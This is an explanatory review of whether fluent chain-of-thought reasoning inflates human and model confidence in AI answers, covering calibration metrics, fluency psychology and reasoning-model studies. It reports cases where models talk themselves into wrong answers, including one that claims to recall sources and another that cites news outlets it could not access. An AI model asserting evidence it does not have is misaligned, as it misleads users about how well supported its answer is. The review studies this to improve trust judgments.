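# Does fluent chain-of-thought inflate confidence in AI conclusions?

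## What would it mean for a chain of thought to inflate confidence?

A chain of thought is text in which a language model works towards an answer before stating it. Users of earlier models had to ask for one, with an instruction such as "think step by step", but developers now train reasoning models to write one by default, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that reach a good result). Writing one raises accuracy on mathematics, programming and other work with many steps. People and other AI systems often read the argument in a chain of thought to decide whether to believe the answer, and the model itself generates its answer with the whole chain as input. A chain of thought inflates confidence if it makes any of them more confident in the answer by more than it raises the chance that the answer is right.

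Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, give a possible example of a chain of thought inflating confidence. They asked gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, what year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of the AAAI, an AI research society. The model had no internet access and was told to answer only if sure and otherwise to reply "I don't know". At the low reasoning-effort setting, it wrote a few lines considering 2011, 2012 and 2014, noted that it was uncertain, and declined to answer. At the high setting, it wrote more than a page. It first considered 2008 and 2004, then "maybe in 2005". It kept returning to 2005, each time claiming a little more support: his CV might list it, the AAAI website has him under that year, "I recall reading that list". Near the end it wrote "I'm fairly sure it's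 2005" and gave that as its answer, but the correct year is 1993.

Someone who doesn't know the year would have little to go on if she saw only "2005". That page also shows her candidate years, repeated double-checking, and apparent care about the instruction to answer only when sure. She would probably end up surer too. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) found that people accept more answers when they see a trace.

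One wrong answer doesn't establish inflation, though. A model that is 90% sure should be wrong one time in ten, and this could be one of those times. A claim of inflation only makes sense over many answers and with some rule for how much the reasoning should have counted.

### What readers actually see

"The reasoning" can mean several kinds of text. A reasoning trace is the chain of thought exactly as the model generated it. A summary is a condensed version of the trace, typically written by a second model. A post-hoc explanation is a justification written after the answer is settled, and its writer need not have seen the trace.

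Palod and colleagues show one calculus problem in each form. The task is to integrate x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2, and the model's answer, π²/4 − 2, is correct. The raw trace, from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, starts with a shortcut for integrals of this type, followed by a doubt ("But wait: Is that property always valid?"), a derivation of the shortcut from scratch, and some fussing over the output format. The summary, by GPT-4o-mini, keeps the shortcut and the result but omits the doubt and the derivation. It also wrongly calls the integrand symmetric, when only the x² cos x part is. The post-hoc explanation, by DeepSeek V3, reads like a textbook solution. The researchers gave DeepSeek V3 the problem and the answer and told it to explain why the answer "is correct", and they used the same instruction for wrong answers. An explanation produced that way can alert readers to a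 wrong answer only if the explanation itself is bad.

Developers who build on the leading closed models never receive a raw trace, so their users can't see one either. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers current in November 2026, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but on the newer Claude models they have to request it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement as of June 2026, with raw reasoning withheld and summaries available on request, and Google describes a similar one for Gemini. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the company's interface does return the chain of thought itself, in a field next to the answer. Anyone who runs a downloadable model can also read the trace.

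So an experiment in which people read raw DeepSeek traces is fairly direct evidence about readers of such traces, but applying its result to people using Claude or ChatGPT requires an extra assumption. The worked steps in a reasoning model's visible answer are closer to a post-hoc explanation than to a trace, because the model has usually reached a result before writing them.

### What "fluent" covers

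People call a chain of thought fluent for at least four reasons, and these can come apart.

In psychology, fluency is the ease with which something is read or comes to mind. A text is coherent if its steps follow from one another without contradiction, but a coherent text can still be false. Length is the number of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Confident tone comes from wording, such as "definitely" rather than "maybe".

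The Mylopoulos trace is long, but it scores poorly on most of the other criteria. It is tedious, hedges nearly throughout, and names different people as the first AAAI Fellows each time it returns to them. Zhao and colleagues report another wrong answer that is almost the opposite in these respects. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the amount of a bail bond in a 2006 Florida arrest, for which the reference answer is $3,000. The account of the model's thinking is short, smooth and confident, and says that CNN, *The New York Times* and summaries of court documents all give $2 million, although the model had no access to any of them.

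To attribute inflated confidence to one property of a chain of thought, an experiment has to hold the others constant. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) partly does this. Its participants saw an image with a scenario, a model's chain of thought and its yes-or-no moral judgment. The study varies the tone of the reasoning with specific markers of certainty or doubt, and treats flaws in the reasoning (gaps, inconsistencies, inventions) separately. It is much harder to isolate one property by comparing ordinary models with reasoning models. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* that reasoning models differ in more than length. They also explore alternatives, check themselves and backtrack, and their traces are full of phrases like "I think" and "maybe" that other models rarely produce. Switching to a reasoning model therefore makes the text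 both longer and less confident in tone.

### How sure is the model?

"The model's confidence" is ambiguous too, and studies measure at least three quantities under that name.

Token probability is the most direct measure of confidence. At every step, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and researchers can read off the probability of the tokens that make up the answer. This probability depends on all the text before it, including the model's own reasoning. In a small experiment, *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) had a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) reason and answer, then do so again with the earlier rounds still in its input. From the second round on, the probability of the answer rose to almost 1, but accuracy did not improve. The probability then measured how predictable the answer was given the preceding text, rather than how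 likely it was to be true.

Stated, or verbalized, confidence is what the model writes when asked how sure it is. Yoon and colleagues had their models choose from ten bins, from "Almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked for a number from 0 to 100, and the models often gave more than 85 for wrong answers. They used stated confidence partly because the makers of the best closed reasoning models generally don't release token probabilities.

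Finally, confidence can show in whether a model answers or abstains, which is what changed in the Mylopoulos case. The model withheld its best guess, 2012, at low effort, but gave a different guess at high effort. This shows that something crossed a threshold but not by how much, and the threshold varies with the wording of the instruction and with the model. When Zhao and colleagues told GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 to answer only if sure, both abstained on over 80% of questions, and the researchers had to drop the instruction for those two models. They count wrong answers as a share of all questions, so a model can lower its "hallucination ratio" just by abstaining more often.

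### Scoring confidence against accuracy

Confidence is well calibrated when it matches accuracy: of the answers to which a model gives 80% confidence, 80% are right. As a formula, for every confidence level p,

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p

Real models miss this, and the usual summary of how badly is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort n answers into bins by confidence. For each bin B, take the gap between the share of right answers, acc(B), and the average confidence, conf(B). Then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size |B|:

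ECE = Σ (|B| / n) × |acc(B) − conf(B)|

Say a model answers 20 questions and only ever states 90% or 50%.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. The model is overconfident in the top row and underconfident in the bottom one. Its average confidence is 0.70 and its accuracy is 0.65, so overall it is overconfident by only 5 percentage points. ECE ignores the direction of the error, so a study that reports only a rise in ECE hasn't shown that confidence went up.

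It has another weakness. Suppose the model had stated 65% for all 20 answers. Its ECE would be a perfect zero, and its confidence would be useless for picking out the 7 wrong ones. The ability to do that is discrimination, and the standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is easier to understand as a probability. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random:

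AUROC = P(right one has higher confidence) + ½ P(the two are tied)

An AUROC of 1 means confidence sorts right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 is chance. The model in the table gets about 0.55, and the one that always states 65% gets exactly 0.5. AUROC doesn't measure whether the overall level of confidence is too high or too low. Yoon and colleagues encountered this problem on multiple-choice tests, where some non-reasoning models stated 95% if the answer they had worked out was among the options and 85% if they had to pick the nearest one. Those two values sorted right from wrong better than the confidence of some reasoning models did, even though both were far too high.

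The Brier score is sensitive to both faults. Write y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, and average the squared errors:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. The model in the table scores 0.25, the same as if it had stated 50% every time. Always stating 65% would have scored about 0.23, so varying the stated confidence from answer to answer made the model's score slightly worse.

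Expected calibration error (ECE) can fall simply because accuracy rises. If a model always states 90% confidence, and longer reasoning raises its accuracy from 60% to 80%, its ECE falls from 0.30 to 0.10, even though the model is no better at identifying when it is wrong. Mei and colleagues give this as the reason ECE and accuracy were so strongly negatively correlated in most of the models they tested.

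### Scoring a reader

Readers often don't give a probability. They accept the answer or reject it, and signal detection theory has the tools for that. The hit rate H is the share of right answers that a reader accepts, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of wrong answers that she accepts. (Accepting a wrong AI answer is also known as overreliance.) From the two rates come

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

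where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.84) ≈ 1. The first quantity, d′, is sensitivity, meaning how well the reader tells right from wrong. The second, c, is response bias, and a negative value means a leaning towards acceptance.

In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw only an answer accepted 60.4% of the right ones and 54.2% of the wrong ones. Their d′, which measures how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was about 0.16, barely better than guessing. Their c, which measures bias and is negative when people lean towards accepting, was about −0.18. If an explanation raised those acceptance rates to 75% and 70%, c would fall to −0.60 while d′ stayed at about 0.15. People would accept more answers without getting better at telling which were right. If the explanation raised only the acceptance of right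 answers, c would still fall, but d′ would rise too, and the extra trust would be at least partly justified.

The same paper reports "false trust", the share of *accepted* answers that are wrong. It is easy to confuse with the false-alarm rate, but it depends heavily on how often the AI is right. The researchers made exactly half the answers wrong, and false trust was 47.3% among people who saw only the answer. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, the same behavior would have produced a false trust of about 9%.

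### When is confidence inflated?

What remains is the rule for how much a trace ought to count. Bayes' theorem supplies one. A trace should raise belief only by the ratio of how often such a trace accompanies right answers to how often it accompanies wrong ones:

odds(right | trace) = odds(right) × P(trace | right) / P(trace | wrong)

In a made-up example, a model gets 70% of one kind of question right, and a sound-looking trace comes with 90% of its right answers and 75% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 700 are right and 630 of those have a sound-looking trace, while 300 are wrong and 225 of those have one too. So 630 of the 855 answers with sound-looking traces are right, and a reader who starts at 70% confidence should move only to about 74% on seeing such a trace. The increase is small because right answers are only 1.2 times as likely as wrong ones to have one. A reader who moves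 to 90% is overconfident by 16 points, and would expect about 86 wrong answers among the 855 when there are 225. Confidence of 90% would be justified if only about 23% of wrong answers had sound-looking traces.

A trace that doesn't look sound is more informative here. Such traces accompany 70 right answers and 75 wrong ones, so seeing one should lower a reader's confidence from 70% to 48%. A reader who raises their confidence for every sound-looking trace but doesn't lower it for the others will be overconfident on average, even if each increase is small.

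Readers can easily misapply the test in two ways. The first is to count the benefit of reasoning twice. The 70% is the model's accuracy *with* its reasoning, so it already includes that benefit, and a reader who thinks "it thought hard about this, so it's probably right" counts it again. The second is to overlook that the ratio depends on what the reader can detect. It may be enormous for someone who can check each step of a proof, because she learns much more than that the proof looks sound. For someone who can only see that the text is long and tidy, the ratio depends on how well length and tidiness predict a correct answer, which varies by model and task and which researchers have to measure.

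For the model that writes the trace, reasoning inflates confidence when it leaves the model's stated confidence further above its accuracy than before. Testing this requires comparing confidence and accuracy on the same questions with less and with more reasoning. If stated confidence rises from 75% to 90% while accuracy rises from 60% to 65%, 10 points of the 15-point rise are inflation, because accuracy rose by only 5. A rise in confidence can instead be a correction if the model started out underconfident. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time might raise its stated confidence from 50% to 71% with no real change in accuracy.

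## Does fluency make people too sure, and does giving reasons?

Psychologists ran experiments on both questions for decades before anyone trained a reasoning model. In some experiments, they gave people material that was easy to take in and measured whether people believed it more. In others, they had people write down their own reasons or explanations and measured the effect on their confidence. Someone reading a chain of thought is in roughly the same position as the people given easy material, while a model generating one is, at least on the surface, in the position of the people who wrote.

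### Repetition

Repetition is the best-studied way to make a statement easy to process. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had college students rate their belief in 60 plausible statements from 1 to 7 in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Few students would have known which statements were true (one was "Basketball became an Olympic discipline in 1925"). Twenty statements appeared on all three lists, and the other forty on each list were new. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, with increases for both true and false statements, while the ratings of the new ones stayed flat.

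Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Most of them think that people find a statement easier to process when they have seen it before, and take this ease, or fluency, as a sign of truth. Bernstein (2005) points out that Hasher and colleagues hadn't described the effect in terms of fluency. In a rival account, repetition strengthens the links between the ideas in a statement, so that it fits together better in memory, and people respond to something more like coherence than ease.

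Researchers compare such experiments using standardized effect sizes. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, and Hedges' g is nearly the same but corrects for small samples. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They estimated g at 0.37 after correcting for the suspiciously large effects reported by small studies in this literature. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement is higher than a randomly chosen rating of a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

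*The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010), an earlier meta-analysis of 51 studies, separated two comparisons. The effect was d = 0.39 when a statement's second rating was compared with its first, and about 0.5 when repeated statements were compared with new ones in the same session. The smaller number is more relevant to inflated confidence because it is based on ratings of the same claim at two readings.

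The effect of repetition can look tiny in raw units, and one repetition doesn't take people from doubt to certainty. In *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, a registered replication with 296 people, participants gave new trivia statements an average truth rating of 2.80 and repeated ones 2.95. For conspiracy statements, the averages were 2.83 and 2.91. But the gain depends little on whether the statement is true. Ye and colleagues found effect sizes (g) of 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. In signal detection terms, repetition mostly shifts people's bias towards "true" and does little for their ability to tell true from false.

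The effect of repetition depends a good deal on what people do at the first reading. In studies where participants had to judge truth on first sight, g was 0.10, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with 0.47 in studies where they just read the statements. The protection from judging truth early seems to wear off after about two days. That may be why the students in the 1977 experiment still showed the effect, since they judged every statement at every session but the sessions were two weeks apart. General warnings that some statements were false made no detectable difference. But when a specific sign of falsehood came with the first showing, repeated statements on average seemed less true than new ones. Those signs included hedges like "it is unlikely that", although only seven effect sizes bear on hedges. These comparisons are all between studies that also differ in other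 ways, and Ye and colleagues could adjust for only some of the differences.

A long trace can repeat a claim many times, as the one about John Mylopoulos did with the year 2005. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that judged truth kept rising with the number of showings. Paraphrases seem to raise judged truth about as much as exact repeats. But participants in this literature usually see isolated claims scattered among many others, rather than one claim repeated eight times in a single argument, which a reader might find either persuasive or suspicious.

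### Ease without repetition

Repetition also makes a statement familiar, and people have decent reasons to trust what is familiar. To test ease of reading by itself, researchers change how a statement looks. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 sentences such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some sentences were in blue or red, which stand out well on a white screen, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which don't. The students judged the highly visible sentences true more often than chance, while their judgments of the less visible ones were at chance.

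This is probably the most cited evidence that ease alone produces belief, but it is weaker than its reputation suggests. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, put its effect size at a d of only 0.13. The similar experiments they list have values from 0.12 to 1.65, a wide range for what is supposed to be one effect. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the colors did affect ease of reading, but contrast made no difference to judged truth. After pooling their data with the published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

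Rhyme has a better record, though it's less clear that rhyme works through fluency. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999), in *The Keats heuristic*, collected 30 obscure rhyming sayings and swapped one word in each for a synonym, so that "Woes unite foes" became "Woes unite enemies" or "Misfortunes unite foes". Sixty students rated how accurately each saying described human behavior, from 1 to 9. The rhyming versions averaged 6.38 and the two altered versions 5.15 and 5.33. When asked afterwards whether they thought rhyming sayings were more accurate than others, all 60 students said no. They also rated the rhyming versions no easier to understand (7.06 against 6.83 and 7.11), so if ease was responsible, it was a kind they couldn't report. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh suggested that people treat beauty as a sign of truth, which they called the Keats heuristic.

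A year later the same pair published *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), in which they told some participants to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its content. The rhyming versions' advantage shrank, but this result has not clearly held up. Tonković and Marković (2025), in *Bez alata nema posla. Efekt rime u izrekama*, repeated the experiment in Croatian with 153 young adults. Under normal instructions, rhyming sayings scored 5.28 out of 7 and their altered versions 5.04. Among people told to attend only to meaning, the scores were 5.19 and 5.10. The second gap was smaller, but not significantly so, and the researchers concluded that the instruction had not removed the effect. Both gaps were much smaller than the gap of more than a point in the 1999 experiment.

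A lecture is more like a persuasive argument than any of these manipulations. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2013), Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues showed students one of two videos, each about a minute long, in which an instructor explained why calico cats are nearly always female. In one, the instructor stood upright, looked at the camera and spoke smoothly without notes. In the other, she hunched over her notes and read the same script haltingly. Students who saw the smooth version expected to remember about half of the material, while those who saw the halting one expected to remember about a quarter. On the test, both groups remembered about a quarter.

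The students' confidence was clearly inflated relative to their performance, since the smooth delivery raised how well they expected to do but had almost no effect on how much they learned. Smooth speech may have felt easier to follow, or the students may have believed that good lecturers teach more and reasoned from that. *Perceptual Fluency Affects Judgments of Learning Non-analytically and Analytically* describes an experiment on single words that separates these explanations. The researchers flashed a matching word before some of the targets, which made people name those targets faster. People expected to remember those words better only when the flashed word was obvious, so that they could have had a theory about why it would help. Researchers still dispute whether ease itself raises people's estimates of their own learning.

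In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) described psychological findings and followed each with an explanation that was either sound or circular, meaning that it just restated the finding. Half of each kind also included information about the brain that didn't improve the logic. Lay readers preferred sound explanations overall. But the brain information made circular explanations noticeably more satisfying to them, raising their average rating from clearly unsatisfying to about neutral, and it had much less effect on the sound ones. It also swayed students taking a neuroscience course, but not experts.

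Repetition raises belief in true and false statements about equally, whereas the irrelevant brain information made readers worse at telling good explanations from bad ones. This effect also has little to do with ease, since a sentence about frontal lobe circuitry doesn't make a text easier to read. It isn't limited to neuroscience either. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016), in *The Seductive Allure Is a Reductive Allure*, found a similar preference when they explained findings in other sciences with irrelevant material from a more basic science. People seem to prefer explanations that refer to a more basic science, whether or not the reference is useful. For readers of technical reasoning, this preference may be a bigger hazard than smooth prose.

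If ease makes people complacent, difficulty should make them think harder, but a well-known result supporting this didn't replicate. Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007), in *Overcoming Intuition*, gave 40 Princeton students a test of three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and students have to work out the price of the ball. Most people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5. Of the students who got the test in a normal font, 90% made at least one mistake, compared with 35% of those who got it in small, faint italics. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled the original study with 16 replication attempts, covering more than 7,000 people. They found that difficult fonts slowed people down slightly but had no effect on how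 many problems they solved.

### When ease is good evidence

Being influenced by fluency isn't always a mistake. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, use Bayes' theorem to argue that people are justified in treating ease as a sign of truth, as long as most of the statements they have come across are true. Suppose someone has heard 80 true statements and 20 false ones about a subject. If a statement feels easy because she has heard it before, it has an 80% chance of being true, so she is right to lean towards believing it.

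Silva and colleagues give two reasons to expect everyday life to be like this. First, people mostly say what they believe to be true. Second, a fact has one true version and any number of false ones, so wrong answers are split among many versions. If 40 out of 100 people know the year a city was founded, and the other 60 are split evenly among ten wrong years, a listener hears the right year 40 times and each wrong year six times. The right year becomes the most familiar even though most of the speakers were wrong.

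In the laboratory, researchers remove the link between ease and truth. They repeat equal numbers of true and false statements, or pick the colors at random, so that an easy statement is no more likely to be true than a hard one. The ratio in Bayes' theorem is then 1, so any extra belief in the easy statements is a mistake. These experiments show that people use ease as a cue to truth, but they can't show that this makes people overconfident in ordinary life, because that depends on how often easy statements are true there.

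Some evidence also suggests that people can learn a new rule when the old one fails. In an experiment by Unkelbach, which Silva and colleagues describe and extend, participants judged very easy statements ("Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher") and got feedback on each. All the true statements were in pale colors and all the false ones in strong colors. Participants then judged statements they couldn't know, without feedback, and rated the pale ones true more often. Silva and colleagues found the same reversal harder to teach with repetition in place of color. They had expected this, since one training session would have to overcome a lifetime of hearing true things repeated.

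But a feeling of ease may be of little use for judging whether a text on an unfamiliar subject is right. *Truth feels easy* reports five experiments, with 712 people in all, on whether true statements are easier to process. Participants judged statements they knew to be true easier to read than statements they knew to be false. There was no such difference for statements whose truth they didn't know, so the feeling of ease may come partly from knowledge.

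How easy an argument is to follow can also be evidence of how good it is. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* points out that a coherent, logically valid argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one. A reader who stumbles over a step has sometimes found a flaw in the reasoning. But smooth wording can also make an argument feel easy to follow, and people are more sensitive to that feeling than to its source.

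People judge claims by more than fluency. Schwarz, Newman and Leach (2017), in *Making the truth stick & the myths fade*, list five criteria people use to judge a claim: whether others accept it, how much evidence supports it, whether it fits what they already believe, whether it is coherent, and whether its source is credible. In one experiment in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, participants saw statements from an expert, a layperson or an unknown source, with or without a picture that gave no evidence but presumably made the statement easier to process. The source affected how true they thought the statement was, but the picture didn't. A chain of thought bears on more of the five criteria than a legible font does, because it appears to offer evidence and to be coherent. It may therefore be more persuasive than anything in the fluency experiments, and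 also more informative.

### Giving reasons for an answer

People judging an unfamiliar claim search their memory for related thoughts. They probably look for thoughts that confirm the claim, according to Newman, Garry and Unkelbach (2015). If so, people who work out reasons for an answer will mostly find reasons in its favor and end up too sure of it.

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested how giving reasons affects confidence in *Reasons for Confidence* (1980). Participants answered two-choice general-knowledge questions and stated the probability that they had chosen the right answer. In the first experiment, for some of the questions, they had to list reasons for and against each answer before choosing. This brought their confidence markedly closer to their accuracy. In the second experiment, participants chose an answer first and then wrote one reason supporting it, one reason against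 it, or one of each. Only writing a reason against the answer improved the match between confidence and accuracy.

In this study's second experiment, people who wrote a reason supporting their answer were about as overconfident as people who wrote nothing, so the study doesn't show that writing supporting reasons makes people overconfident. Writing a supporting reason probably added nothing new because people had already thought of such reasons when picking their answer, whereas they didn't normally think of reasons against it. Unlike most other experiments on self-generated reasons, this one compared people's confidence with whether their answers were correct, so it could measure overconfidence.

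Most of the evidence that justifying a claim raises confidence in it comes from a different kind of study, in which the researcher supplies the claim. Koehler reviewed this work in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). In one typical experiment, people imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 US presidential election, and then thought that outcome more likely. In another, people read a real patient's case history and explained how it might have led to a later event, such as a suicide or a run for political office. They then rated that event as more likely, even when the researchers had told them from the start that it was hypothetical and that nobody knew what had happened to the patient.

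Koehler argued that any task that makes people temporarily treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it. During the task, they see the problem in terms of the hypothesis, read ambiguous evidence as favoring it, and stop looking for alternatives. They don't fully undo these effects afterward. The instruction that Palod and colleagues used for their post-hoc explanations would make a human writer treat a hypothesis as true in the same way.

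Belief produced this way can outlast the evidence for it. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, gave people two case studies of firefighters. Some people read cases suggesting that risk-takers make better firefighters, and others read cases suggesting the opposite. Most of the belief survived after the researchers told participants that the cases were fictitious. In a second experiment, it survived more strongly among people who had explained in writing why the relationship would hold. It is plausible both that risk-takers act decisively in a fire and that cautious people avoid fatal errors, and someone who has worked out either argument still has it after the data are gone.

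Arguing the other side helps in these studies. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, had supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies of whether it deters murder, one with results on each side. People given ordinary instructions found the study that agreed with them more convincing and came away more extreme. So did people urged to be as objective and unbiased as possible. The bias disappeared in another group, who had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Trying to be fair wasn't enough without a specific procedure, probably because people already think they're being fair.

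This experiment has no right answer, so it shows that considering the opposite removes a bias in weighing evidence but doesn't show that it makes people more accurate. Considering the opposite can also fail if it is hard to do. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, asked people to recall either six or twelve times when they had behaved assertively. Those who recalled twelve had more evidence of their assertiveness, but they rated themselves as less assertive than those who recalled six. Twelve examples are hard to find, and people seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that there weren't many. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found the same pattern when people listed ways a historical event could have turned out differently. Those who had to list ten thought the actual outcome more inevitable than those who had to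 list two.

So having more reasons doesn't reliably make people surer. Their confidence also depends on how easily the reasons came to mind, which can outweigh how many there are. Fluency therefore matters when people produce reasons as well as when they read them, and longer deliberation may not raise their confidence.

### Explaining how something works

Rozenblit and Keil found an exception to the rule that explaining makes people surer. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), they asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as a zipper, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock. People then wrote out, step by step, how some of the devices work, and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, because they had felt that they knew how a lock works, for example, and found partway through the explanation that they didn't. The researchers called this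 false sense of understanding the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for other kinds of knowledge. When people described a procedure, such as how to bake cookies, or told the plot of a film, their ratings hardly changed, so they had judged that knowledge more or less correctly from the start.

Explaining how a lock works lowers people's confidence, while explaining a patient's suicide raises it. Part of the reason is probably that a lock has parts that must connect, so someone who can't say what the pins do can see that her explanation is missing a step. A story about why a patient killed himself has no such gaps, because almost any detail in a case history can serve as a cause.

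The two kinds of experiment also measure different things. Koehler's cases concern how likely people think a claim is. Rozenblit and Keil asked people how well they understood things such as zippers, not whether those things work. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, tried to connect the two. After people explained in detail how a policy, such as a carbon trading scheme, would work, they rated their own understanding lower and took less extreme positions on the policy. Listing reasons for their position didn't make it less extreme.

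*Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) repeated those experiments with more people. As before, people rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain how a policy would work, but their positions on the policies didn't change. People can realize that they don't know how something would work and stay just as sure that it's a good idea, so lower ratings of understanding are weak evidence of lower confidence in a conclusion.

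### Two predictions

This literature yields two predictions about reasoning before an answer. First, reasoning that only builds a case for one answer should raise confidence more than accuracy. The evidence for this is strongest when the answer comes first and the reasoning afterwards, as in the experiments that Koehler reviewed. It is weaker when people choose their own answer and then add a supporting reason, which made no difference in Koriat's experiment. Second, reasoning that examines alternatives or looks for flaws in the favored answer should bring confidence back towards accuracy. Some reasoning models generate text that looks like this, with doubts and second attempts, but whether it has the same effect on their confidence needs to be tested separately.

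The second prediction depends on the reasoner being too sure at the start. Reasons against an answer tend to lower confidence, so they would make an underconfident reasoner worse calibrated.

If the explanation of the lock experiment is right, one-sided reasoning should also do more harm on questions of recall than on mathematics. Writing out a proof can expose a missing step, much as explaining a lock does. Trying to recall the year someone received an honor is more like explaining the patient's suicide, because you can make any year sound plausible and the steps don't have to follow from one another.

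Applying any of these findings to a chain of thought is a big extrapolation. Most of these experiments varied how easy something was to read or which side the reasons supported, not how many pages of argument came before the conclusion. Participants typically read single sentences or short paragraphs, and when they wrote reasons, they gave one or a few. In most cases, everything a participant read or wrote about a claim was shorter than the trace about John Mylopoulos.

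## Does longer reasoning make a model's confidence more or less accurate?

Two papers from 2025 seem to give opposite answers. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models stated their confidence more accurately than ordinary models in 33 of 36 comparisons, and that the confidence got more accurate as the chain of thought went on. Mei and colleagues concluded that reasoning models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning".

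The papers conflict mostly because they compared different things. Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary models that also wrote out their reasoning, while Mei and colleagues compared the same reasoning models at low, medium and high effort. Mei and colleagues' own averages show calibration improving with effort, and the overconfidence appears mainly where extra effort produced few additional correct answers. The two teams also asked for confidence in different formats, which matters more than one would expect.

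### Reasoning models against ordinary ones

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models, each with about 32 billion parameters, to ordinary models from the same families, one for each reasoning model. Every model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Two sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, contain short factual questions on which reasoning barely changes accuracy, so more correct answers alone can't explain better calibration there. The other four contain harder multiple-choice questions.

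The ordinary models were given the same instructions as the reasoning models, including to reason step by step, so the study compares long, exploratory chains of thought with shorter, more direct ones rather than with no reasoning at all.

The clearest comparison is between Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model built on the same base. On TriviaQA their accuracy was similar, at 71.8% and 72.7%, but the reasoning model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the ordinary model. The ordinary model put more than 80% of its answers in the two confidence bins centered on 85% and 95%, while the reasoning model spread its answers more widely. On NonambigQA, which is harder, the reasoning model's ECE was 0.195, lower than the ordinary model's 0.297 but still large. The reasoning model got half of those questions wrong and rarely stated a confidence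 below 55%.

The count of 33 out of 36 should be 32. A comparison counts as a win if the reasoning model did better on every calibration measure, and the three exceptions the paper discusses are all on AUROC. Its full tables contain a fourth, on mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, where R1-Distill had a higher ECE than the ordinary Qwen model (0.105 against 0.094). The main tables also give identical results for two reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, to the third decimal on every measure and every set of questions, which is almost certainly a copying error. Leaving out either model would leave 26 wins in 30, so the overall result still holds.

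The duplicated rows are still unfortunate, because Qwen3 can run with thinking on or off, which allows a comparison without changing the model. The paper's appendix has separate Qwen3 results from a version of the experiment in which models gave only a verbal label, such as "Highly likely". Thinking reduced ECE from 0.169 to 0.079 on TriviaQA and from 0.370 to 0.246 on NonambigQA.

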